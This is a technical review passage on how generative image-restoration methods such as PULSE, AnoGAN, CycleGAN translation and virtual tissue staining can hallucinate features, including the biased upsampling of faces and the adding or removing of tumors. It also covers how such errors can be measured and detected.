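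When the unknown image was a generator output, the search recovered it almost perfectly. For real faces, the average squared error per pixel was 0.028 with 500 measurements and still 0.020 when the search could use the whole image. If the search found the closest outputs, most of the error came from the distance between the faces and the generator's range, the set of images it can produce. The faces were new portraits from the same collection as the training images, so an unusual face could be much farther from that range.

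The operator can estimate the true error by holding back some random measurements from the search and comparing them with the restored image. With 50 held-back Gaussian measurements and little noise, the estimate of the squared error has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/50}$, or 20%. This works even when the image lies outside the generator's range.

### When the measurements leave almost everything open

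That check doesn't help with enlarging a small photograph, because none of the measurements contain the missing detail. Bora and colleagues also warn that their theorem may not apply to this task.

A 16×16 color picture contains 768 numbers, while a 1024×1024 picture contains 3,145,728. Suppose that each pixel in the small picture is the average of a 64×64 block in the large one. A mole that covers 80 of the block's 4,096 pixels, and is darker than the skin by 30% of the brightness range, changes the average by 0.6% of that range, or about one and a half of the usual 256 brightness levels. A restored face can therefore gain or lose a mole and still match the small picture almost exactly.

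Errors that fit the measurements are also harder for a trained detector to find. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a network that looks for hallucinations, or realistic-looking but wrong features, using only the restored image and the measurements. Its area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that it scores a random faulty image above a random good one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.91 for artificial errors that contradicted the measurements, 0.77 for artificial errors that agreed with them, and 0.73 on the output of real restoration methods.

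In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) used StyleGAN to enlarge faces from 16×16 to 1024×1024 pixels. They objected to Bora and colleagues' penalty on $\lVert z\rVert^2$ because it pulls latent vectors toward the origin, while random draws lie near a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of latent dimensions. They restricted the search to that sphere instead.

With StyleGAN, searching over a single vector $z$ didn't produce faces that matched the small pictures. This is unsurprising, since the search had 512 numbers to adjust and 768 to match. Menon and colleagues therefore gave the 18 layers separate vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{18}$, as in W+ inversion, but added a penalty on the angles $\theta$ between them:

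$$\sum_{i<j}\theta(v_i,v_j)^2.$$

The search also kept each vector close to the kind the mapping network normally produces. Loosening the constraints further generally led to unrealistic faces or images that weren't faces.

"PULSE: Self-Supervised Photo Upsampling via Latent Space Exploration of Generative Models" claims that restricting the search to ordinary latent vectors guarantees realistic outputs. That claim is too strong, because even ordinary latent vectors can produce bad images. In one of the paper's own examples, PULSE added a messy patch of hair to match two dark pixels.

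Still, the faces usually looked convincing. The table below shows how 40 people rated eightfold enlargements on a scale of 1 to 5, and how closely the enlargements matched the original photographs. FSRNet and FSRGAN are networks trained on pairs of small and large faces, and the last two methods use simple interpolation.

| Method | Average rating | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 3.74 | – |
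| PULSE | 3.60 | 22.01 dB |
| FSRGAN | 2.92 | 24.55 dB |
| FSRNet | 2.77 | 25.93 dB |
| Bicubic interpolation | 1.34 | 23.40 dB |
| Nearest-neighbor interpolation | 1.01 | 21.78 dB |

PULSE got the highest ratings of any method but was less accurate than bicubic interpolation. At 1024×1024, its faces scored better than real photographs on an automatic measure of naturalness (2.47 against 3.90, where lower is better). Menon and colleagues did not aim for pixel accuracy, and they say the faces belong to imaginary people and can't help identify anyone. Different starting points gave visibly different faces for the same small picture.

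PULSE also returned clean faces from inputs with added noise or motion blur. This is useful for improving a damaged portrait, but it means a sharp result is not evidence of a good input.

### Why PULSE favored white faces

PULSE drew criticism for turning small pictures of people of color into white faces. Menon and colleagues investigated several possible causes.

They first considered whether the search region excluded faces of people of color. Neither changing the sphere's radius nor trying many random starting points had any apparent effect. They then measured how often the search found any face that matched the small picture, using a dataset with a more even balance of groups. The search succeeded in 79.2% of runs on Black faces, 83.4% on white faces and 87.0% to 90.2% on the other five groups. Since white faces had the second-lowest rate, failed searches can't be the main explanation.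 The success rate also doesn't measure whether the face PULSE found looked like the person.

Menon and colleagues concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN. They cite an earlier analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's generated faces were white and 10.1% were Black. If a small picture fit a typical white face and a typical Black face equally well, a method that chose between them in proportion to these frequencies would return the white face 88% of the time, and a method that chose the more common face would always return the white one.

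The frequencies come from StyleGAN and its training data, but the developers of a restoration method choose to fill in missing detail from those frequencies and to show a single face as the answer. The generator's bias alone therefore doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. Better training data would reduce the bias but wouldn't make it possible to recover the missing detail.

The original evaluation was also unlikely to reveal the problem, because it used CelebA-HQ, in which almost 90% of the faces are white. The search never failed on that dataset. Testing any generator on images that resemble its training data provides little evidence about how well it handles people whom both sets underrepresent.

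### Letting the solution leave the range

One remedy is to add a correction $v$ to the generator's output and search for both together:

$$\min_{z,v}\;\lVert A(G(z)+v)-y\rVert^2+\mu\lVert v\rVert_1.$$

The penalty is the sum of the absolute values in $v$, so minimizing it tends to make most of them zero. The generator can then produce the ordinary anatomy while $v$ adds a small lesion. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) lists such "sparse deviations" among the alternatives to searching only the generator's range.

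Finding a correction with $s$ nonzero numbers among $n$ takes an additional $s\log(n/s)$ random measurements, up to a constant factor. For 50 nonzero numbers in a 64×64 color image, that is about 275 before the constant factor. The correction can also fit noise, so the result may look less clean. It can't recover a mole from a 16×16 photograph, because many different corrections have the same block averages.

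Another option is an invertible model, such as a normalizing flow, which has a latent vector for every image, so the error no longer includes a distance to the range. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* cites experiments by three groups in which invertible models performed better than generators with few latent numbers. But an invertible model can also represent every bad image, so the method must use probabilities to choose among the images that fit the measurements. Flows can give higher likelihoods to smooth images unlike their training data than to images like it, so those probabilities may be unreliable for unusual images.

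Developers can also train a network on pairs of poor and good images to minimize the squared error. Menon and colleagues explain that this causes blur because the best single answer is the average of all the images that fit the poor one. If a mole could equally well be in either of two places, the average has a faint mole in both. The blur can at least warn the viewer that the detail is uncertain. These networks also have trouble with unfamiliar data. FSRNet and FSRGAN gave blurry, distorted results when Menon and colleagues trained them on one collection of faces and tested them on another.

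### Screening scans with AnoGAN

Anomaly screening benefits from a generator that can't reproduce unusual images. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2017) introduced AnoGAN, which learns only from healthy scans and so needs no labeled examples of disease.

They trained a DCGAN on a million 64×64 patches from 270 retinal scans without fluid. To screen a new patch $x$, AnoGAN takes 500 steps to find a latent vector $z$ and then computes

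$$0.9\sum|x-G(z)|+0.1\sum|f(x)-f(G(z))|.$$

The first sum compares pixels, and the second compares $f$, the features in an intermediate layer of the discriminator. A high score means the generator couldn't reproduce the patch well. The pixel differences also show where the suspected anomaly is.

The test set had 8,192 patches from ten healthy scans and ten scans with retinal fluid. AnoGAN reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for an adversarially trained autoencoder and 0.72 for the discriminator's own output. The autoencoder did worse because it tended to reproduce the anomalies too.

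At the chosen threshold, AnoGAN flagged 72.8% of the patches with fluid and 10.7% of the others. Its precision, the share of flagged patches that contained fluid, was 88.3%. These three figures imply that about 53% of all the test patches had fluid. If only 1% did, as might happen in screening, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%. Because the experts had marked only fluid, some of the apparent false alarms may have been other abnormalities, as Schlegl and colleagues point out. But they chose the threshold using the test results, which makes the error rates somewhat optimistic.

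Reconstruction error works when an anomaly changes the image more than the generator's usual mistakes do. Suppose the generator's reconstruction of a healthy patch is off by 0.05 per pixel on average, for a total of 205. A lesion of 25 pixels that differ by 0.5 adds 12.5. If the total for healthy patches varies by 10%, or about 20, the lesion can easily go undetected in the score. A map of the pixel differences might still show it.

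The retinal scans suited AnoGAN because Schlegl and colleagues had flattened the retina and standardized the brightness, which made healthy patches more alike. Reconstruction error was less reliable in later tests on less uniform images by Webster and colleagues and by Friedman and Weiss. Anyone considering AnoGAN should therefore compare it with a simple search for the nearest training image, on the anomalies that matter in practice, including small and smooth ones.

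AnoGAN's search for a latent vector is also slow. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a successor that trains an encoder to supply the vector, which makes screening much faster. But a high score may also mean that the encoder supplied a poor vector, so users need to measure false alarms again.

### Tumors added and removed by image translation

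Image translation turns one kind of image into another, such as one type of MRI scan into another with different contrast. The translated scan can look normal and still be wrong for the patient.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed this with tumors. They translated synthetic brain images from Flair to T1, two types of MRI. For each of three training methods, they trained 11 models, varying the share of T1 training images with tumors from 0% to 100%. They then translated 300 new images and used a classifier to detect tumors in the results.

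CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images, had the largest bias. Tumors appeared in half of its Flair training images in every run, but the share of translated images with tumors rose with the share of T1 training images that had them. Models removed tumors when all their T1 training images were healthy and added them when all were diseased.

CycleGAN can remove tumors from the images it translates because its discriminator rewards outputs that match the set of real T1 images as a whole. If 50% of the inputs have tumors but only 10% of the T1 images do, the generator must remove at least four in five tumors to match that set perfectly. CycleGAN also requires that translating an image back restore the original, but the generator can encode the information needed for this in the translated image in a form that is hard to see.

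A conditional GAN trained on matching pairs gave more stable diagnoses, though its pixel errors still changed with the share of tumors in the training data. A network trained only to minimize pixel differences had the least bias. It failed mainly when it had to translate a tumor after training on images without any.

The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the experiment gives a poor estimate of how many tumors changed. However, the example images show the same trend, and Cohen and colleagues had the true T1 image for every input. They call the most extreme cases a caricature, since real training sets are rarely all healthy or all diseased, but hospitals could easily collect the two types of scan from groups with different rates of disease. The researchers advise against using translated images for diagnosis without a way to verify them, but do not object to using them as extra training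 data.

### Checking virtually stained tissue

Pathologists usually stain tissue with dyes before examining it under a microscope. In virtual staining, a generator takes an image of unstained tissue and predicts what the stained tissue would look like. This saves time and preserves the sample, but the generator may add nonexistent tumor cells or leave out real nuclei.

*A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AQuA, which checks a virtually stained image without a chemically stained one for comparison. AQuA repeatedly turns the virtually stained image back into an unstained one and stains it again. Errors accumulate over five cycles, and a classifier uses the resulting sequence of images to accept or reject the original virtual stain.

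AQuA was 99.8% accurate on about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% accurate on about 2,400 lung images. It detected 99.8% of the bad kidney images and 99.5% of the bad lung images. But the researchers labeled an image "bad" if it came from a staining model they had stopped training early, and "good" if it came from a fully trained one. The accuracy therefore measures how well AQuA recognizes images from undertrained models. It doesn't show how often AQuA detects a rare invented nucleus in the output of a good model, because that image would be labeled "good".

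The comparison with three pathologists has the same weakness. AQuA rejected all 61 kidney images and all 40 lung images from the undertrained models, while the pathologists accepted some of them. Several of the accepted images lacked nuclei that were visible in the chemical stain. This is good evidence that experts can't rely on appearance alone, but weaker evidence for the claim of "superhuman" accuracy, because the researchers used only images on which the pathologists agreed and AQuA had trained on images from undertrained models.

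The preprint *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (2024) describes one lung image that its automated checker, AQuA, accepted but pathologists rejected. The image consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, which were rare in the training data. So a checker trained on the same kinds of tissue as the generator may fail on the same unfamiliar cases.

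AQuA did correctly reject one type of failure absent from its training, images from models that had overfitted to a small training set. Averaging its scores over several images also separated 20 overfitted and 20 undertrained models from 20 good ones without error. The faults in the bad models' images were fairly severe, including blur and many missing nuclei. A harder test would use the chemical stain of the same tissue to mark individual errors in images from good models, and count how many AQuA finds.

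Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024) looked for signs of hallucination in the staining model's internal features. They found that hallucinations aren't necessarily easier to detect in models that produce fewer of them. A laboratory should therefore measure both the error rate and the share of errors its checker misses.

*CHEM* (2025) notes that there is no common framework for detecting and measuring hallucinations in images, and *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) calls for standard evaluation protocols.

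The usual image-quality scores are not enough to judge a virtual stain. *On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications* (2025) reports notable errors in virtual stains with high PSNR, including a bright glare over a dividing cell. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) found that some common metrics missed failures on out-of-distribution images of live cells. It recommends also checking whether software can outline the right structures and whether measurements of the cells stay the same.

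A realistic appearance is a poor substitute for these checks. In a blind test of the diffusion model in *HistDiT* (2026), immunologists couldn't consistently tell virtual stains from real ones. The test didn't establish whether the virtual stains would lead to the right diagnosis, which the researchers left for later work with pathologists.

Some laboratories also screen the input. *Scalable, trustworthy generative model for virtual multi-staining from H&E whole slide images* describes using a discriminator to examine 47,984 small images of conventionally stained tissue before converting them to other stains. The images it flagged were typically background or badly degraded. This can keep unusable images from the generator, but a clean image of a rare disease could pass the screen and still get a wrong stain.

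Comparing diagnoses is closer to what matters for patients. In *Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies*, diagnoses from virtual and chemical stains agreed in about 80% to 95% of cases. The researchers consider this strong evidence that the stains are equivalent, because pathologists also disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. Having the same pathologists read the chemically stained slides twice would show how much of the 5% to 20% disagreement comes from the readers rather than the virtual stain.
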